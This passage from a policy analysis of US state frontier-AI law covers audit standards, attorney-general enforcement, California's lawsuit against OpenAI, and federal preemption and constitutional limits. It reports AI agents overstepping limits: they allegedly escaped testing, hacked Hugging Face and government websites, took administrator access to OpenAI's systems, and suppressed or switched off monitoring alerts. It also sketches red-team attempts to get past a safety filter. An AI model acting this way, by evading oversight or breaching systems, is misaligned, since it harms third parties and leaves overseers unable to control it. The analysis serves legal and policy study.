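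Agreed standards will probably take longer to develop. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, where it refers to a detailed body of rules. Frontier AI has nothing comparable. One auditor could accept the written record of a safety test as proof that it took place while another repeats the test, and both could claim to follow best practice. The Illinois agency could help by publishing guidance, even if it isn't binding.

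The July version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to set both a minimum standard for compliance and an advanced one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about every field that uses AI, and TechNet, a trade group, warned that Ohio and Connecticut were developing frameworks of their own. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed this but still called a state system for verification organizations premature. The state will therefore judge whether auditors are competent without having defined what a competent audit contains. In November, Newsom's panel again recommended state standards.

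Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cited an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the register. That is several times what California's Department of Justice expected to spend on its duties under SB 53.

### Trade secrets

An auditor with full access sees a developer's most valuable information, and any copies kept at the auditor's office could be stolen. Developers therefore have good reason to make auditors read sensitive files on site. But an auditor who cannot keep copies may be unable to defend the findings against the developer or in court. State rules could also conflict. Illinois lets a developer forbid an auditor to retain materials, while California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep supporting documents for at least ten years. A firm that audited the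 same company under both laws might have to break one of them or leave the important documents out of its file. A sealed archive at the developer's premises, which neither side could alter alone, would satisfy the purpose of both rules, though AB 1405 might need an amendment to allow it.

Anthropic's June proposal for federal law offers a reasonable compromise. Evaluators could not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost, but could otherwise publish their concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review. They would also assess whether the redactions in the developer's public report were appropriate.

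### A company that keeps every promise

Suppose a developer's framework promises special safeguards only if a model correctly answers at least 38 of 40 questions on a written virology test. Specialists average 24. A senior committee must review each result. The developer's new model scores 37, so the committee records the score and approves the release with an ordinary filter.

In Illinois, a compliance auditor would review the test record and the minutes, find no broken promises, and report that the company had substantially complied. The auditor would not have to mention that the threshold was far too high, because the recommendations required by the statute concern compliance. The company would then publish a favorable summary.

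An adequacy reviewer would object to the threshold immediately. The model already does far better than the specialists, and its one-question margin means nothing. A model that gets 92.5 percent of such questions right would vary from one set of 40 to another by a standard deviation of about

√(40 × 0.925 × 0.075) ≈ 1.7 questions,

so a different set could easily have put it over the line. The reviewer would report that the framework does not control the risk, but would not know how well the filter works. An auditor under SB 1047 would probably have reached a similar conclusion, because few people would call this reasonable care.

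A safety evaluator would test the filter by trying to get past it. Suppose testers make 200 attempts to get help with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, and 24 succeed. That 12 percent failure rate is too high, so the company repairs the filter, which then blocks 300 attempts in a row. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because a filter that failed that often would block 300 independent attempts about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, 10,000 similar attempts by real users would produce about 100 successes, and determined attackers may find methods that the testers did not think of.

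### False comfort

Critics of audits worry that the public will read "passed" as "safe". That worry would be justified for the Illinois audit in this example, and the company could show its clean report to a California jury if the audit met California's standards. A law can reduce the danger by requiring the published summary to state, in its first lines, that the auditor did not assess whether the model was safe. AB 1405 already requires auditors to describe an audit's limitations, but these descriptions tend to appear at the end of the report.

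Compliance audits may give false comfort, but labeling them honestly and adding adequacy reviews is a better response than doing without them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the public had only OpenAI's and the Midas Project's competing readings of the framework. An auditor would have had to choose one and sign an explanation of the choice.

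## Enforcement by the attorney general

An auditor who finds that a company has broken a promise can report it but cannot punish the company. In California, New York and Illinois, punishing the company is the job of the attorney general, the state's elected chief lawyer. The main example so far is California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI, although it relies on older laws.

### What an attorney general can do

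A case usually begins with an investigation, which does not require proof that anyone has broken the law. The attorney general asks a company for documents and answers, and can follow up with a formal demand called an investigative subpoena. In California, if the company ignores the subpoena, the attorney general has to ask a judge to order compliance, and the company can object that the demands are too broad. There is no automatic penalty for ignoring a subpoena.

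Filing a lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. Its lawyers can question the company's staff under oath and ask the judge to punish the company for withholding evidence. They can also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial, after weighing the state's chance of winning and the harm that a wrong decision would do to each side. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two. An injunction can therefore serve some of the same purposes as an emergency shutdown order, but a judge looks at the evidence first.

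A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the government for breaking a law. The state has to prove that the violation more likely than not took place, but it does not have to prove a crime. Damages are separate and compensate the people who were harmed.

The OpenAI case moved at the usual pace. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit came 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

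### Why private people cannot sue under these laws

Only the attorney general can recover penalties under California's SB 53, though employees who suffer retaliation can sue. The RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue over a violation.

The usual argument for letting only the attorney general enforce the law is that a late report or a vague framework rarely injures anyone in particular. If any member of the public could sue, lawyers would search every document for mistakes, and companies would write as little as possible. A single enforcer also interprets the law more consistently. The drawback is that nobody else can act if the attorney general is short of staff or unwilling. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could not sue under SB 53.

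The restriction does not apply to older laws. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private plaintiff accuses OpenAI of negligence and of selling a defective product without adequate warnings. A broader complaint from four advocacy groups, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It is dated four days before Bonta's suit and cites reports of thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

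These groups ask only for an injunction. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties and, unlike an attorney general, must show that they lost money or property themselves. An advocacy group can sometimes meet that test by showing that it diverted staff and money to deal with the problem, but the companies will dispute this.

### What a violation costs

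The table shows the maximum penalty under each law for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue and a model whose training compute cost $139 million, the price calculated earlier for 10^26 operations.

| Measure | Maximum penalty | Main conditions | First violation by this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the compute cost, then 30% | Death, injury, theft, harm to property or an imminent threat to public safety | $13.9 million |
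| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers only; amount depends on severity | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, first text | $10 million, then $30 million | Amount depends on severity; no harm required | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | No harm required | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Must be proportionate | $600 million |

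Among the American measures, SB 1047 had the largest penalties for an expensive model, but a developer would have paid a civil penalty only if its violation hurt or endangered someone. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction for other violations. If a violation caused harm, the state could also have sought punitive damages. The bill would have required courts to hold affiliated companies liable too if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid paying.

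SB 53 removes that condition and sets much lower penalties. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or violating its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them. If a frontier start-up with $400 million in revenue skipped its reports, the attorney general would have to use another law to punish it.

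New York's legislature first passed penalties ten times as high as California's, and Governor Hochul's amendment cut them to roughly California's level. Illinois also leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who should find it easier to build a case because the office receives incident reports and redacted audits directly.

A penalty of $1 million is small next to what a company can gain from a violation. Suppose the company in the table promises ten days of safety tests before every release, and its new model will raise revenue by 5 percent. Skipping the tests brings in

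($20 billion × 5% ÷ 365) × 10 ≈ $27 million

of extra revenue, at a cost of at most $1 million for one violation. If the state would discover only one such lapse in four, the penalty would have to be nearly $110 million to remove the incentive. (Revenue is not profit, and a company would also lose customers' trust, so the true gap is narrower.) Much depends on how a court counts. SB 53 does not specify whether ten days of missing tests are one violation or ten, and a drafter should settle that in the statute.

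### What California alleges

Bonta's complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He filed it on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. The complaint also lists 100 "Does", placeholders that let the state add defendants later.

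California's central allegation is that OpenAI should have foreseen the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarizes several other incidents in the filing. OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack. Agents also allegedly broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The state says the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days.

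Bonta argues that OpenAI had plenty of warning. According to CBS News, he alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. He also notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost a decade. The complaint cites two later admissions by the company, according to the Associated Press. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

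These last points suggest that OpenAI knew about the danger, which supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable. But OpenAI can reply that it did not hide the risk, since it had warned the public about it for years.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding the "full universe of incidents known to the company" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, the number of incidents in the suit is a minimum.

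### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The first claim relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and protects consumers as well as competitors. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone or that a customer relied on its statements.

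The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. The state argues that OpenAI's testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office objected that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

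California courts have extended nuisance law to products before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint hazards from older homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But the lead was already in those homes, while most of the harm in Bonta's theory has yet to happen. The complaint also describes that harm very broadly. According to Johnson, it warns that anything relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk in a future loss of control. A judge may worry that the same reasoning would make every software company with poor security a nuisance.

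The unfair competition claim looks stronger. It depends on what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did, and the company has already published a good deal about its agents' actions.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem common to all the major laboratories. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the intrusion the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. He said it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. None of this contradicts the main facts. The dispute is more about whether OpenAI should have foreseen them and whether its earlier promises were misleading. No court has ruled on either question.

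### What the state could win

California wants an injunction, civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which means giving up profits made through the misconduct. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of the 80 known incidents counted as one violation, the total would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant,

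or $400,000 for the two named defendants. A company with $20 billion in revenue takes in $200,000 about every five minutes.

The total could be far higher if a court counted the misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 communications. If OpenAI's safety assurances reached 100,000 Californians and the court counted a violation for each person, the maximum would be $250 million, or $2,500 per violation. Bonta would first have to persuade the judge that a general statement about careful testing deceives people in the same way as a brochure about a medical device.

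Disgorgement is equally difficult to calculate. One of the two models in the attack was unreleased and so had no customers. The state could argue that OpenAI saved money on safeguards, or that hurried testing let it release later models sooner. If proper precautions would have delayed a product by a month, and it earned $50 million in profit that month, the state could claim that profit. OpenAI would answer that it might have taken the precautions without delaying the product. Since 2024, California law has let the attorney general, but not private plaintiffs, seek disgorgement in these cases.

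Unless the court counts each consumer as a separate violation, the injunction is the most important remedy. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the injunction would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. The order would need to be specific, because a company can't be punished for disobeying a command to be "adequately" safe. A useful order might require a tested way to halt a job, a time limit for answering alerts and regular reports from an outside expert.

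Large cases of this kind often end in a settlement, and OpenAI could settle without admitting fault. The settlement might require OpenAI to accept the kind of outside review that legislators removed from SB 53. It would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta, which would be a poor result if the problem is as common as OpenAI says.

### Why California did not use SB 53

Neither of the two claims relies on SB 53, although its penalties are much larger. At $1 million each, 80 violations of SB 53 would cost $80 million, 400 times as much as 80 under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 probably did not cover the conduct. The intrusion fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53 also has no rule on how carefully a company must test a model.

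Under SB 53, Bonta might have argued that OpenAI broke its own framework or made false statements about catastrophic risk. The first claim would have required a sufficiently definite promise in the framework. The second would have required a false statement that concerned a catastrophic risk as the law defines it and fell outside the law's good-faith exception. The Unfair Competition Law has none of these limits, and it applies regardless of how much compute was used to train a model. Bonta could still try to add an SB 53 claim if OpenAI's internal documents support one.

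The choice shows that a state can act against a frontier developer without a frontier AI law, which somewhat supports the view that SB 1047 was unnecessary. But SB 1047 would have given the judge a standard of care to apply. Without it, the judge has to decide with almost no precedent what makes the testing of an AI agent "unfair", and OpenAI can fairly complain that nobody told it the standard beforehand.

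OpenAI itself has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that the company's August proposal would make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI would limit the incidents to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but not agents that took over OpenAI's own systems or switched off its monitors, which are arguably clearer signs that a developer is losing control of a model. Legislators who take up the proposal should add both of these to the definition.

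### Fines in the European Union

The European Union relies on a regulator instead of an elected prosecutor. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The 3 percent limit on fines grows with the company, so it doesn't become trivial for the largest developers the way a fixed sum does. The Commission must still set fines in proportion to the gravity and duration of the violation, and a first fine might be far below the limit.

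The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. Bonta has to ask a judge to enforce his subpoenas, and for now his complaint about OpenAI's answers is another allegation in a lawsuit. American regulators cannot prove a violation without the documents, so a power to fine companies for poor answers would probably help them more than a higher penalty for the violation itself.

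By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it planned formal investigations, which suggests that the answers did not satisfy it. The companies may have a defense, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think the law therefore doesn't cover the escapes, according to TNW. The exemption fits an unreleased model well, but CBS News's account implies that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was already public, which weakens OpenAI's defense. OpenAI identified one of the models as GPT-5.6, according to Engadget.

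### Acting before harm or after it

In July 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators to drop most of the enforcement that SB 1047 allowed before any harm occurred, and instead hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might force companies to take the wrong ones. After an accident, a court can see what went wrong and what would have prevented it.

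Punishing developers only after harm occurs has the same weaknesses as ordinary negligence law, since no developer could pay for the damage from an engineered epidemic. It also wastes the information in near misses. If agents escape 80 times and cause serious trouble once, the other 79 escapes are a warning, but the company faces no penalty for them.

Bonta's suit falls between the two. It responds to an actual intrusion with a victim, so the judge will not have to rely on predictions alone, but Bonta filed it before anyone had died. In general, the best time for enforcement may be after a near miss, when there is some evidence to judge by and the remedy can still prevent the worse event.

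A lawsuit can change how a company tests its next model, but courts are too slow to stop an attack in progress. An attack that lasts two and a half days is over long before a lawsuit that takes 118 days to prepare is filed. Even a restraining order requires somebody to know about the attack while it is happening, and OpenAI did not. An incident in progress calls for the company's own controls or an emergency order.

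### Elected prosecutors and publicity

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and suing a famous AI company attracts attention. Florida's James Uthmeier presented a June lawsuit as the first of its kind, judging by the title of his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. The complaint also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. These nine suits mostly concern what ChatGPT tells its users, including children, rather than catastrophic risk.

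Bonta has also sought publicity. He announced the suit on social media and promoted it again in a weekly newsletter, which Reuters covered in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The publicity is not evidence that the case is weak, and it could also draw attention to a loss. Unlike a shutdown order, a lawsuit takes effect only if a judge agrees.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out deserves more weight. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, according to Constantin, and California has sued neither. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic, so other suits may follow. A prosecutor with few specialists can't sue every company at once, and there are decent reasons to begin with OpenAI. Its agents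 did well-documented damage to another company, and Bonta says OpenAI withheld evidence.

The more serious danger is that prosecutors will go after the companies that disclose the most. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. A competitor that never looked for escapes, or found them and kept quiet, has given Bonta no evidence for a complaint, so companies have a reason not to look for incidents or report them. An attorney general can reduce this incentive by publishing an enforcement policy that promises lower penalties for prompt and complete disclosure, and higher ones for incidents discovered some other way. New York's act already makes penalties easier to scale, since a second violation can cost three times as much as a first. A legislature could go further and make concealment a separate violation with a much larger penalty.

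## Whether a state may regulate frontier models

Congress could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with one statute, and a court could strike down any of them as unconstitutional. Neither had happened by early December 2026, so the states could still enforce their laws. Congress has several proposals before it, and each treats the states differently.

### Floors and ceilings

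Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by listing in a statute what states may no longer do. Courts can also infer preemption if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state regulation.

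A federal floor lets states demand more than federal law does. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and many states require much more. A federal ceiling stops states from going further. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and one state required a report within 48. Under a floor, developers in that state would have to report within 48 hours, but under a ceiling they could take 72. If another state allowed 15 days, developers there would have to meet the 72-hour federal deadline under either a floor or a ceiling.

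A moratorium blocks state laws without putting federal rules in their place. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill but withdrew the proposal after strong public opposition, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*.

### The executive order of December 2025

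President Trump next tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money they do not need for building networks.

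An executive order directs federal officials but cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The funding threat is also limited, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions of a grant clearly, and Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the broadband program in 2021.

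On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The commission's theory would be especially hard to apply to SB 53, which forbids developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, because a company can easily obey both that rule and the federal ban on deceiving consumers.

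The order has had more effect in statehouses than in court. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI law, HB 286. The White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate in February that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

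New York, Illinois and California still passed AI safety or auditing laws in 2026. The federal pressure worked on a Republican legislature and on a state whose governor had doubted the law since signing it, which suggests that such pressure mostly helps a law's existing opponents.

### The Great American AI Act

Only Congress can preempt a state law outright. The first serious attempt to do so for frontier models came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI.

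A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The federal government would have taken over the rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers, and state attorneys general would have helped enforce them. The draft would also have preempted AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

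Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned the current minimum standard into a maximum. On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against many other state laws. The fear was reasonable, because almost any rule about a finished product also affects how its maker builds it. A ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm, for example, may force a developer to change how it trains its model.

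The expiry date on preemption was less of a concession than it seemed, because the federal transparency and audit requirements would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress had then failed to act, developers would have had no federal duties, and states would have had to resume enforcing old laws or write new ones.

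### The FRONTIER Act and the word "new"

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, so it could continue.

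The bill does not define "new". It could mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal act, which would leave existing state laws in force, or obligations beyond the federal ones. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) suggests a third meaning, since it says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The table shows how much the bill's effect depends on the meaning of "new".

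| State rule | "New" means later than the act | "New" means beyond federal duties | Sponsors' summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports | Stay | Stay where they match federal duties | Displaced |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Stays | Mostly stays, since the bill requires a similar audit | Displaced |
| Stricter incident reporting adopted after the act | Barred | Barred | Barred |
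| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Stay | Stay | Probably stay |
| A duty to be able to shut a model down | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

The sponsors' reading has some support in the text, which forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such rules. But a summary does not have the force of law, and "new" is an odd word to use if the sponsors wanted to displace existing statutes. Congress has written clearer clauses, such as the one in the federal law on medical devices, which bars state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court has allowed states to enforce duties that match the federal requirements.

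As the last row of the table shows, the bill's three areas of preemption do not include shutdown requirements or a general duty of care. Oddly, a state might therefore lose its mild disclosure rules but still be free to pass something like SB 1047. A developer could argue that such a law conflicts with the bill's system of emergency orders, but the preemption clause would not settle the question.

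The clause has two other gaps. First, large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, but the bar on state obligations would take effect immediately. If the bar covers existing laws, Californians could go a year without an enforceable framework. Second, the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models, while the bar on state incident reporting covers any "AI model". If a developer lost control of a smaller model, such as one trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, the federal duty would not apply, and a state might be unable to pass its own law requiring a report. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

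In exchange, the country would get some better rules than any state has. The bill would make theft of a model's weights or loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. Its heavier duties would apply to large developers, defined as those with both over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a framework 30 days late could cost $30 million. State attorneys general could opt in and sue under the federal act, but would have to give way if the U.S. Attorney General brought a case.

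The June draft would have frozen new state rules for three years, but the FRONTIER Act's freeze has no end date. A permanent freeze is much harder to justify for a technology that changes this fast, even if it covers fewer subjects.

### The Senate draft and Trahan's floor

By September, senators were negotiating a different deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and the senior Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court.

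States would give up disclosure laws in exchange for a federal version of what California's governor vetoed in 2024. That could be a good trade for public safety, depending on details that the senators had not settled or published, including who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have. A duty of care that only a reluctant federal agency could enforce might achieve less than a modest state law enforced by an active attorney general.

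The bargaining changed when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that replaces the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte has not signed on, and Trahan may proceed without him.

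If federal law sets a floor, courts may have to decide which law is "more protective". Suppose federal law requires a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, and a state requires one within 48 hours but only if somebody is injured. The state law has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents, so neither law is stricter overall. Congress could avoid the comparison by letting both laws apply unless a company cannot obey both. The developer would then have 48 hours to report a loss of control that injured someone and 72 hours to report any other. Courts would not need to rank the laws, because a weaker state law would do no harm.

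Trahan's version will be hard to pass. The present bill expires with this Congress on January 3, so she will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and need 60 votes to end a filibuster. President Trump, who wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, could then veto the bill. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and up to 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. At a Washington panel on December 1, Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

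### Interstate commerce

Even if Congress does nothing, a developer can argue that one state may not regulate a national industry. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce excessively. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

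The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers spent their lives in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to rebuild their barns or lose the California market. The producers argued that the law was invalid because in practice it controlled farming elsewhere, and because its costs outweighed its benefits to Californians. They did not claim that it discriminated against them.

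The Court rejected the first argument because many ordinary state laws affect how people do business elsewhere. The producers also lost on the second argument, but the justices disagreed about why. Some thought judges cannot weigh a farmer's costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty, while others thought the producers had not alleged a substantial enough burden. Most of the justices kept the older balancing test, under which a court can strike down a law whose burden is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

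SB 53's requirement to publish a transparency report should pass easily because it applies equally to developers from Texas and San Francisco and costs little. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue spent $10 million a year on state paperwork, that would be 0.05 percent of its revenue. The pork producers alleged that their costs would rise by about 9 percent, and they still lost. The Illinois audit is a little more vulnerable because it examines work that a company may do entirely in California. But California's pork rules also affected barns in Iowa, and Illinois, like California, regulates companies that choose to do business in the state.

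A California shutdown order would be much harder to defend than the pork law in *Ross*, which let farmers keep selling ordinary pork in Ohio. A complete shutdown would take a model away from hospitals there, and the Court left room to strike down a law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state. A developer with its headquarters and engineers in San Francisco has an obvious connection, and stopping an imminent catastrophe is a far greater local benefit than easing consumers' moral concerns. California's case would be weaker if the developer and its servers were both outside the state, especially if the order lasted for months. Requiring developers to have a shutdown system is legally safer than ordering a shutdown because it does not interrupt service.

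### Compelled speech

Laws that rely on disclosure face a different objection under the First Amendment, which limits what a government can make people say as well as what it can forbid. Courts usually uphold a reasonable rule that makes a business state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products, such as a list of ingredients, if it is not too burdensome. Courts may apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels opinions on a disputed subject. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn, which it usually fails to do.

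*X Corp. v. Bonta* suggests where the First Amendment may limit state reporting requirements. A California law required large social media companies to tell the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about such posts. In September 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held that these reports probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that online companies write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

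The second case is the more worrying one for SB 53, since it concerned a risk assessment. The parts of the law differ a good deal in how exposed they are:

- An incident report gives a date and a short description of what happened. This is factual, and governments demand similar reports from airlines and chemical plants.
- The basic part of a transparency report covers matters such as the release date and intended uses, which are also facts about a product.
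- The summary of a catastrophic risk assessment requires judgment. A developer that considers such risks imaginary could object to discussing them in the state's terms.

California has good answers even on the last item. The social media reports concerned companies' opinions of other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns physical harm and theft. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this a serious weakness in a safety law, but it makes the law easier to defend in court because the state is not dictating an opinion.

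Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes disclosure as a way to gather information for future policy. That purpose would probably be too general to survive strict scrutiny, and the state would do better to stress preventing deaths. A drafter can further reduce the legal risk by asking for facts instead of assessments: which tests the developer ran, how the model scored, and which safeguards were in place at release.

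Courts have begun to consider disclosure laws written for AI. xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, arguing that the required summaries of training data would reveal trade secrets and compel speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The ruling is mildly encouraging for SB 53, but SB 53 requires developers to disclose risk assessments, which are less purely factual than a list of data sources.

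A duty of care largely avoids the First Amendment objection to disclosure requirements, because it regulates a developer's conduct rather than its speech. California replaced SB 1047's duties with SB 53's disclosure requirements, which were easier to pass but gave companies a better First Amendment argument.

### The case for one national rule

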